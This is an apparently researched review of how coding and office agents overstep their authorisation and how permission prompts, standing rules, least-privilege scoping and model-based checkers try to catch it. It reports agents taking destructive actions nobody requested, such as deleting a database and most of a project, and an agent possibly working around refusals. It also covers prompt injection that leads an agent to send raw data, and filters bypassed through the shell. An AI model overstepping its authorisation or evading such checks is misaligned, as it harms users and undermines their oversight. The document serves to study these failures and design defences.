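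Of the observed overreach, 63.4% came in tasks where the unauthorised action would directly damage safety or privacy. The rest came in tasks where the action would cause no such damage, such as reacting to the user's own pull request. This split partly reflects the mix of tasks the researchers built, so they also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the action was harmful. Agents overreached in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the harmless ones, a gap that could be due to chance. They did not reliably take more care when the action was harmful.

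In another set of 87 pairs, ordinary pressures led to overreach in 23.5% of runs and malicious injections led to it in 17.6%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Much of this overreach would continue even with defences against attackers.

Ordinary work probably produces less overreach per task than the 19.2% figure, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped. But they counted only the actions on each task's list and gave each run five minutes, while an agent that works through the night has many more chances to go too far. The test is therefore better suited to comparing models and settings than to predicting how many accidents a company will have.

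Agents that asked the simulated user something before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and subject area. Asking may not explain the gap, since some tasks may both invite questions and make overreach less likely. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed, which a real person answering dozens of prompts may not do.

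## Do people who approve each action stop the dangerous ones?

Real people refuse far fewer unauthorised actions than the simulated user in Zhang and colleagues' test. The largest measurement of their refusals comes from an experiment Anthropic ran before making its permission checker the default in Claude Code.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested its permission checker on the same commands.

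The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The checker stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that the checker allowed. The rest of the comparison follows from the totals:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker stopped alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the checker stopped and about 5% of those it missed. At least for these commands, people did not make up for what the checker missed.

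Testers also got worse at refusing dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. A programmer who answers 30 prompts an hour reaches 50 in less than two hours.

### How far the result carries over to real work

The 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often programmers would stop a command aimed at their own company's live database. The testers worked in a test environment and, unlike Crane, who stood to lose his customers' bookings, had nothing of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful, or may have led them to assume that the organisers had made everything safe.

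The decline from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to the setting, because the testers had as little to lose at the first prompt as at the fiftieth. Differences between testers could still explain some of it. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap, and testers who had already answered 50 prompts by then may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary commands. If they refused 13% of those too, they showed almost no ability to tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones, but if they refused only 1%, they were much more likely to refuse a command when it was dangerous. Anthropic hasn't published the dangerous commands either, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resemble the ones its checker was built to block.

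Some evidence comes from people whose own work was at stake. Anthropic took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how much harm each contained and how clearly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, without an explicit request, the agent did something at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%.

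This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because users chose their own mode. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged harmless auto-mode sessions more readily. Still, they suggest that the artificial setting doesn't fully explain the testers' poor results.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The experiment supports the idea that many of them click by reflex, but the approval rate alone does not, because most requests are safe. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models as agents, found that only 0.8% of almost a million tool calls appeared to be irreversible. That sample covers all kinds of agents and includes calls that would never raise a prompt, so the figure is only a rough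 guide to how rare dangerous requests are.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 permission requests are dangerous. One user refuses all 10, along with 20 safe requests because the agent has misunderstood the task. Another refuses one dangerous request and 29 safe ones. Both approve 97% of requests, so their approval rates don't show that the first user caught every dangerous request and the second missed nine out of ten. Measuring that difference requires knowing which requests were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

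Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, but only 3% of its permission requests. People who click through commands evidently still read some of what the agent shows them.

Plans are easier to judge than individual actions because they describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted without knowing what a shell command does. They also see it before the work starts, when they are still thinking about the task. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design, so the 39% rejection rate does not mean that they catch thirteen times as many threats. Some dangerous actions also never appear in a plan. For example, the agent at PocketOS decided to delete a storage volume only after it encountered an unexpected credential problem.

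People also do better when a prompt describes an everyday consequence. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. About 88% of them approved an unrequested phone call to an airport, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. They may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers partly because they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language.

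### Why attention fades

Research on browser warnings shows that people don't ignore every security message. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 paper by Akhawe and Felt, examined more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users. Users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through more of the SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm that a connection is secure. Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings* reported rates of 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome for these. The two browsers may attract different people, but a gap that wide suggests that a warning's design matters.

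A coding agent's approval prompt usually appears because no rule covers the command, whereas a browser shows a malware warning only when it has found something suspicious. The command is usually fine, so users who have approved a hundred prompts without a problem have good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Approval fatigue comes partly from tiredness and partly from this reasonable expectation, which can lead users to approve the rare dangerous command.

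Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, sets in quickly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a 2021 review, cites a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes how both behavioural responses and neural responses, measured with brain scans, weaken as people see warnings again.

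*When information security depends on font size* summarises research which found that habituation can spread even to warnings a person has never seen, if they look like familiar notifications. This is a particular problem for agents, because a harness may show the same-looking approval box for listing files and for deleting a database. Anthropic's testers faced this situation, since only the text inside the prompt had changed.

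### What the prompt leaves out

Attention doesn't help if the prompt lacks the information needed for a decision. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine because many projects have a setup script with that name, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. To judge the request properly, the user would have to read the script and any other programs it starts. A build command can hide even more. If an outside package that the project depends on is malicious, the build can read the user's private login key while the prompt shows only `cargo build`.

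Long commands can be just as hard to judge. Zhong and colleagues reproduce an approval prompt from Codex for a request to replace one word in a file. The agent had combined the edit with error checks and a search on one line. Codex also offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who accepted would have approved many later edits on the basis of one harmless edit.

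An approval prompt can also omit what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has already allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so even someone who reads the prompt carefully would probably approve it.

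Hossain and colleagues tested how much better approval prompts would help by assigning 80 volunteers to four versions. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The most basic version briefly described the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call, and the third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of events. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence, for example by stating that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

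| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information may have helped further, but the gain is uncertain (an adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). It didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the organised prompt.

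Better decisions took about twice as long. For a programmer who answers 30 prompts an hour, switching from the shortest prompt to the organised one would raise reading time from about 8 minutes an hour to 17. Participants also rated both detailed versions as much more demanding, so people would have more reason to skim prompts after the first few dozen.

The study probably shows reviewers at their best. Half the requests were unsafe, and nobody made more than 12 decisions after the practice rounds. The participants were suspicious enough to refuse between 8% and 14% of the safe requests, whereas Claude Code users refuse 3% of all requests. Even then, with the best prompt, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

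### What only the user knows

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that whether an agent's action is acceptable depends on what the user wants, which a model can only infer from incomplete evidence. This is the strongest argument for keeping people involved, and it doesn't depend on their being good at spotting bad commands.

One difficulty is that people write imprecise requests. A checker can't tell from "Fix this bug" which files the agent may change along the way. "Read the file and follow its instructions" appears to authorise anything an attacker has put in the file. Even a checker that reasons well will have these problems if it judges each action against the request.

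Only the user knows some of the missing information. In the branch-deletion example, a programmer may know that a colleague on leave has unfinished work in one of the eleven branches. If nobody has written that down, even a more capable model can't find it. Wang, Li and Tian cite research in which letting agents ask for clarification improved their success on vaguely described programming tasks by up to 74%.

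Attackers can also target the checker. If an instruction hidden in a web page can take control of the agent, a similar one might mislead the model that judges the agent's actions. Developers can restrict what the checker reads, but Wang, Li and Tian argue that a restricted checker suits only narrow, structured decisions, which exclude the most important ones. A user-written rule avoids this problem. If the rule limits reading to the project folder, the harness can enforce it the same way every time, while a model might misjudge whether a system password file is relevant to a bug.

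Wang, Li and Tian reject the claim that better models will soon make human involvement unnecessary, arguing that information will still be missing and attacks will still be possible as models improve. They answer the objection that people can't keep up with the number of decisions by saying that designers should ask for human judgement more efficiently. Browser makers had a similar problem with users ignoring security warnings, and got better results by making the warnings simpler and less frequent and the safe choice automatic.

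Wang, Li and Tian also cite existing products as evidence. They examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users limit what an agent could reach, 15 asked for approval while the agent ran, and 14 accepted rules written in advance. None used intent anchoring, their term for having a model check each action against the user's request. They concluded that companies had learned from experience to rely on people.

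This part of the argument is weaker now. Auto mode was already available as a preview at the time of the count, and it has since become the default in Claude Code. Its checker looks at whether an action fits what the user intended, which is very close to the category in which the count found no products. The count also covers only which features a product has, and a product can ask for approval thousands of times without stopping anything dangerous.

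The other reasons don't depend on what companies sell, and Anthropic's experiment doesn't refute them. Anyone who read its commands could see they were dangerous, so the testers had no private knowledge that could have helped them outperform the checker. Someone who knows about the colleague's unfinished branch might well catch a deletion that a checker would allow. No one has yet compared people and checkers on a large set of actions that are harmful only because of a fact the user knows.

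But an agent can need information from the user without needing approval for every command. The programmer could protect the colleague's branch by answering one question about which branches to keep, but when asked to approve a long deletion command, might not notice that the branch is on the list. Wang, Li and Tian accept much of this criticism. They say repeated prompts turn people into "OK-button machines", and want models to help people state their intentions with fewer interruptions.

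Michael and Roesner, in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), found that in current products the only alternative to answering prompts is often a model reviewer that users have little or no control over.

### How practitioners decide

Programmers cope by choosing which permission requests to examine. Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners about these requests in their survey. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and about a fifth said they approve them by default. Many look at only part of a request, most often the file name.

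People who approve actions pay more attention when the risk seems higher. About three-quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2% are more willing to approve requests when the agent works in an isolated environment. More than half would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or root access (56.1%), which gives full control of a computer.

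These habits are reasonable, but they work only when a request looks as risky as it is. The command `python3 setup.py` contains no mention of writing or deleting, and sending `report.csv` to an approved auditor looks like part of the job. The habits also weaken over time. A third of respondents said they had become less careful. One interviewee was worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing how they abandoned review altogether with a deadline three hours away.

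People's descriptions of their own attention are weak evidence of how they behave. Seventy per cent of the survey's respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the testers' results, although the two groups did different work. The survey also recruited volunteers from professional networks and online communities, who may care more about the subject than most users. Respondents may believe they read requests carefully because people seldom find out about the dangers they miss.

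Refusing an action may not prevent it. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee concluded that it had found a way around the refusals. It may only have found a legitimate alternative, since agents routinely look for another route after a block, but the user couldn't tell. Refusing one command doesn't indicate whether the user objects to that command or to the whole approach, so Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users specify which.

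### From approving to watching

Many practitioners supervise agents in other ways. In the same survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and half set limits before it starts. Only 30.8% review changes step by step, while 40.2% sometimes let the agent run with little active monitoring.

Anthropic's study of autonomy found a similar pattern in Claude Code's usage records from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of them, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

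Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users don't simply stop paying attention.

It is less clear that watching makes them safer. Anthropic found that people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the main reasons listed, though some of the corrections may have stopped one. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

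The figures also compare different people. The approval data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Some of the change may also come from new users keeping the default setting until they learned how to change it.

Watching an agent works best when mistakes develop slowly and the user can reverse them. A programmer who sees an agent editing the wrong part of a project can stop it and restore the files. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and a person watching the screen would have had to read and understand the command and react in that time. An approval prompt would have held the command until somebody answered, though that person might still have approved it.

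People also supervise agents less as tasks get more complex. Anthropic studied tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. It found some sign of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes more of a person's time.

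Anthropic therefore advises policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action, which it says would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells the agents that such a rule would slow down, but the experiments give its position some support. If a company could meet a legal duty of human oversight by showing more prompts, the duty would not ensure that anyone caught the dangerous actions. Anthropic wants regulators to ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene, which is harder to verify than whether somebody clicked "approve".

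## How narrowly can permissions be drawn?

A harness can apply permissions that someone set in advance instead of asking a person about every action. The usual standard for these permissions is least privilege, a principle that dates from a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes their rule that every program should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", with no access unless someone grants it. Coding agents, by contrast, usually start with access to the user's own files, keys and network connection, and the user has to take access away.

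Few organisations achieve least privilege even for ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites research in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. Least privilege is harder to achieve for agents because the access they need changes with each request. One task may only require reading bug reports and the next may require publishing code, so an agent with permission to do both has more access than the first task requires.

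### What one permission can cover

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to delete the temporary files that a project's tests left in the folder `build/tmp`. The agent proposes `rm -r build/tmp`, which deletes the folder and everything in it. The programmer could allow this with any of several permissions that differ in granularity, which is how narrow a class of actions each permission covers.

| Unit | Example | What else it would allow |
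|---|---|---|
| One call | Run `rm -r build/tmp` once | Nothing, but the agent must ask again next time |
| Command pattern | Run any command that starts with `rm` | Deleting the source code |
| Tool | Use the shell | Running any program |
| Folder | Change or delete anything in `build` | Deleting finished builds stored beside `tmp` |
| Credential | Use a cloud storage key, if the files are in the cloud | Deleting other projects' files |
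| Kind of consequence | Delete things | Deleting emails or database records |
| Task | Do whatever this clean-up needs | Depends on who works out what it needs, and how well |
| Session | Do anything until the session ends | Anything the user's account can do |

A harness can check a command or a folder name mechanically, but it usually needs a model to recognise what kind of consequence an action would have. Yan built a program that uses a model to sort tools by what they can do, based on their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, which forbid a whole category of tools, the program failed to stop 14% of the forbidden tools and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

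A permission can also last too long. *Lingering Authority* (2026) is named for access that stays open after the step that justified it has ended. In its example, an agent needs a second source file only while copying a change into it from the first, but an ordinary allow list leaves that file open for the whole run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to tie permissions to the current task, so that an agent doesn't keep them into the next one.

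When several agents share a task, they may need different access. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that a single policy for the task can't provide this, so an agent that only reads test results gets the same powers as the one editing the code. A model could divide up the access instead, but *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites research in which models tended to give helper agents too much access to the workspace.

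An agent's credentials can allow far more than its task requires. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. With that token, it can call roughly 40 tools, including 16 that make changes, on any repository open to the user. A similarly broad token let an agent delete PocketOS's database. GitHub also offers tokens limited to reading a single repository, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write.

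### There may be no single narrowest permission

Sometimes a task has no single narrowest permission. Let T be the set of operations a task needs, and A(F) the set a permission F allows. F is sufficient if T ⊆ A(F), and narrower than a permission G if A(F) is a proper subset of A(G). Two permissions can both be sufficient without either being narrower than the other.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) gives an example from Google's cloud services. An agent that needs to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, a data-analysis service, could hold either of two permissions. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. The other is read-only but allows 565 operations across 27 services. The first carries more risk of damage and the second more risk of a leak, so the right choice depends on which risk the organisation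 fears more.

Xu used the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to look for tasks with no single narrowest permission. These made up between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, and 3.2% of the main set of Google tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the rates for real work may differ. For such tasks, Xu recommends showing the approver the alternatives.

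### Why rules on command text are weak

Permission rules for shell commands usually match the text of the command, which doesn't reliably indicate what the command will do. For example, a rule against `rm` doesn't stop an agent from deleting files, because the agent can use another program or a one-line script instead.

The same command can also have different effects, depending on its arguments and the files it reads. The clean-up command `make clean`, like `python3 setup.py`, runs instructions stored in the project, which the agent may have just edited. Commands can be chained on one line, so a line that starts with a harmless command may go on to run a harmful one.

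Product makers have put a lot of work into these rules. Zhong and colleagues counted 120 default rules in Codex, supported by about 4,700 lines of code, and 122 in Microsoft's VS Code Copilot, supported by 5,600. Even so, 52 of the 290 reports of file misuse they collected involved a filter that checked a command's text but missed its effect. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools, but the agent could bypass the restriction through the shell.

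Text rules still have some use. A rule against `rm` will catch an agent that runs `rm` by mistake. But a deny rule has to cover every route to the same harm, while an allow rule only has to list commands that are safe. This is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to grant access explicitly instead of listing exceptions. Even an allow rule fails if the command it permits can run other programs.

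Zhong and colleagues propose attaching rules to files and folders instead, and having the file system enforce them. A rule that protects the source code then applies to every command that tries to change it. When the agent tries to open a file that no rule covers, the system can ask the user. This closes the gap for files on the user's machine, but not for requests to outside services, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's storage volume.

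A rigid rule can also lead users to remove protection altogether. One Cursor user in the collection turned off delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A permission limited to the duplicates would have allowed the clean-up without exposing the rest of the project.

### Why rules become broader

Narrow rules are inconvenient because agents rarely write the same command twice. A programmer who allows one Python script will get another prompt when the agent writes a second script. After a few prompts, allowing all Python commands is an easy way to stop them.

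Anthropic's figures from June 2026 suggest that many people do this. Of active command-line users, 49.5% had a handwritten shell allow rule, and almost all of those had a very broad one. About 5% of active users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing everything run through Python. According to Anthropic, the share with a handwritten rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

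The figures show that people don't necessarily write fine-grained rules when they have the option. Even in a settings file with dozens of restrictions, one broad rule can make most of them easy to avoid. The figures don't show how often the broad rules led to harm, or how many of these users were working in containers.

Claude Code's auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because they would let commands skip the permission checker. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who switches to Manual mode for more control over a delicate job may therefore find that an old rule lets every Python command run without a prompt or a check.

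### An experiment with standing rules

Standing rules could work better if they described consequences in plain language instead of commands. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through one day of email, travel and follow-up work. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three designs:

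- **Approval of each action:** participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review:** a model let 8 actions through and sent the other 10, including all the overreach, to the participant.
- **Standing rules:** participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

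| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Standing rules cut prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but weakened protection. After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved relative to approving each action could be due to chance.

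The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules turned 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions into prompts. Participants approved 133 of those, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran. The other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

People in this group approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to review every action. Part of the gap could come from which prompts people saw, since those who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it. But that can't explain all of it, because the group still let through 60% of the overreach when automatic blocks are counted as refusals and automatic runs as approvals. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that any remaining request had already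 passed a test, but the study didn't measure that.

Participants' stated preferences also predicted their later decisions poorly. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule prompted a participant about an overreach action they had earlier said the agent should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Participants still reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a user's sense of control is weak evidence that a permission system protects them.

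Choosing "ask" was understandable, because people had to set the rules without knowing what the agent would do. The spending category, for example, covered both the airport ride the user wanted and the lounge pass the user hadn't requested, so "never" would have blocked both. For private information, "never" would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask".

Assignment to groups was only partly random, because Yan later recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap between standing rules and approving each action was 25.0 points, so the later recruits didn't create the result. That estimate is imprecise, however, because only 16 of the 94 had standing rules.

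The comparison also can't show which feature of the design weakened protection, because the groups differed in who set the policy, when people made decisions and how many actions each decision covered. Rules for a particular recipient or amount of money might have led fewer people to choose "ask". Participants had no real money or messages at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes, too short to show whether people improve their rules with experience.

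Yan suggests that products could use repeated approvals to propose narrower rules. After a user approves several messages to one colleague, for instance, the product could offer to allow messages to that colleague without asking and keep asking about everyone else.

### Permissions worked out from the task

A system could also work out permissions from the user's request. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose that a request to transfer $100 to Bob should authorise only that transfer, whereas current systems often grant the ability to make transfers in general. This depends on the request being specific. Testing PAuth in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) required rewording vague tasks, for example by spelling out which chat channels counted as "necessary". A request to delete temporary files is similarly vague unless someone has said which files are temporary. *Explicit authorization scope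 improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that a clear statement of what the user has authorised also helps permission checkers.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) measured how well a model can predict the permissions a task needs. It used 600 office tasks from a fictional company with six departments, each with a list of which of 15 permissions it required. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100, alongside Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that was given six examples.

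Each of the 15 permissions counted for one, two or three points according to its risk, for a total of 31. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions cut exposure by 27.9% compared with granting all 15. Adding the small model's predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%. That figure includes permissions the system removed by mistake, so we can't judge it without knowing how many tasks lost access they needed.

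The models had to be more or less confident before granting a permission, depending on the setting. Stricter settings granted less unnecessary access but left more tasks without something they needed:

| Model and setting | Unneeded access per task, in risk points | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, strictest | 0.42 | 27% |
| Small model, recommended | 0.53 | 21% |
| Small model, loosest | 0.97 | 16% |
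| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 0.67 | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, same setting as recommended above | 0.91 | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 2.88 | 10% |

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted, averaged across permission types, should be necessary. No setting met both conditions. If a harness asked the user for each missing permission, roughly a fifth of tasks would raise at least one prompt at the recommended setting. That is far fewer prompts than if the user had to approve every action, but Parkinson and colleagues warn that people tend to approve broad increases in access so they can get on with their work.

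These results probably overstate how well the method works. The training and test tasks were all legitimate and came from the same six departments. An attacker who can change the task description could make the model grant too much access. Some errors also came from how the permissions were defined. Weighted by risk, permission to read a database made up 34% of the remaining unneeded access, partly because it didn't separate sensitive records from ordinary ones, so even a better model couldn't have granted access to the ordinary records alone.

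*PRISM* (2026) reports a similar balance using a different method that learns roles from records of past tasks. With these roles, a hijacked agent could do only 15.9% as much damage as one with full access, while agents completed 78.2% of tasks.

More capable models may not solve the problem either. In a benchmark from *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026), leading models both withheld access that a task needed and granted access that it didn't. Making such a model stricter or more lenient would fix one error and worsen the other. *Aletheia* (2026) checks whether a permission is needed by removing it and running the task again. If the project's tests still pass, the task probably didn't need that permission. This works only for repeatable tasks with tests that cover what the user wants.

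Agents also tend to use access they don't need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), cited by Parkinson and colleagues, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. Tu and Tu trained a small model to avoid this, and the share of test runs in which it used excessive access fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. But on the scenarios from *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, it did no measurably better than the untrained version unless it was instructed to prefer weaker tools. Training therefore reduces the use of unnecessary access but doesn't replace limits on what the agent can do.

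### Dangerous combinations

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. If an agent can read private files, read untrusted web pages and send messages, an attacker can use prompt injection to steal data. Someone who approves each permission separately can miss this risk.

Noyan tested rules that prohibited pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. The rules added no protection when the small model was predicting permissions. Without the model, they reduced exposure in three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the prohibited pair. Enforcing the rule only when an agent tries to use the second permission should avoid most of these blocks, though Noyan hasn't tested this.

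Parkinson and colleagues propose charging agents for extra access from a limited budget. The system would multiply the price by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a dangerous combination that the session already includes. For a combination of three elements, the multiplier is 1.5 when the session includes one and 3 when it includes two, and the system refuses the third. Access expires after a set time, but the session's record of what the agent has read remains, because withdrawing access to a private file doesn't remove its contents from the model's memory. The proposal has no experimental results yet.

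### What products leave out

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents as they worked in May and June 2026. The proposals shared three aims: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which users need in order to correct rules that turn out too broad.

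The five commercial agents were Claude's chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. Four offered fixed choices such as "always allow" or "needs approval", and ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. None let users write the more flexible rules found in some of the proposals. Claude Code, which supports such rules, was not among the five.

Even simple settings didn't always work as their names suggested. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking when it was set to "needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. In ChatGPT's chat mode, users had to approve every action covered by a permission and couldn't approve any in advance, but its agent mode could open Gmail in the remote browser without that approval.

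Codex let users turn its automatic reviewer on or off, but only for all tools in a session. A user who trusted it to check file edits therefore couldn't choose to review outgoing email personally. Claude Cowork let users grant access to a folder but not withdraw it within the app. New sessions started without that access, but reopened sessions kept it.

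## Can a second model do the approving?

A permission checker doesn't tire after fifty prompts. Anthropic's checker stopped 89% of a set of dangerous commands, most of which the company's hired testers approved. Other tests of such checkers found miss rates from under 1% to 93%. Most of that variation depends on whether the problem is visible in the command itself.

### One command through auto mode

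Take the earlier request to clean up old branches, in which the agent proposes a command that deletes eleven of them from the shared server. Claude Code handles the command in this order:

1. The harness compares it with the user's permission rules. Suppose no rule covers it.
2. The harness lets through actions that only read, along with most edits to files in the project folder. Deleting branches on a server is neither, so the command goes to the checker.
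3. The checker makes a fast first decision. It answers only yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most commands pass and run at once, but this one probably wouldn't.
4. The same model reads the same text again, now with an instruction to reason before it decides. It looks for a block rule that fits the command, then for an exception to that rule, and then at what the user asked for.
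5. If the checker allows the command, it runs. If not, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of a way around the block. It might ask which branches the user meant.
6. After repeated refusals, the harness goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic gives this very request as one its checker should refuse, because the wording is vague and the deletion is irreversible.

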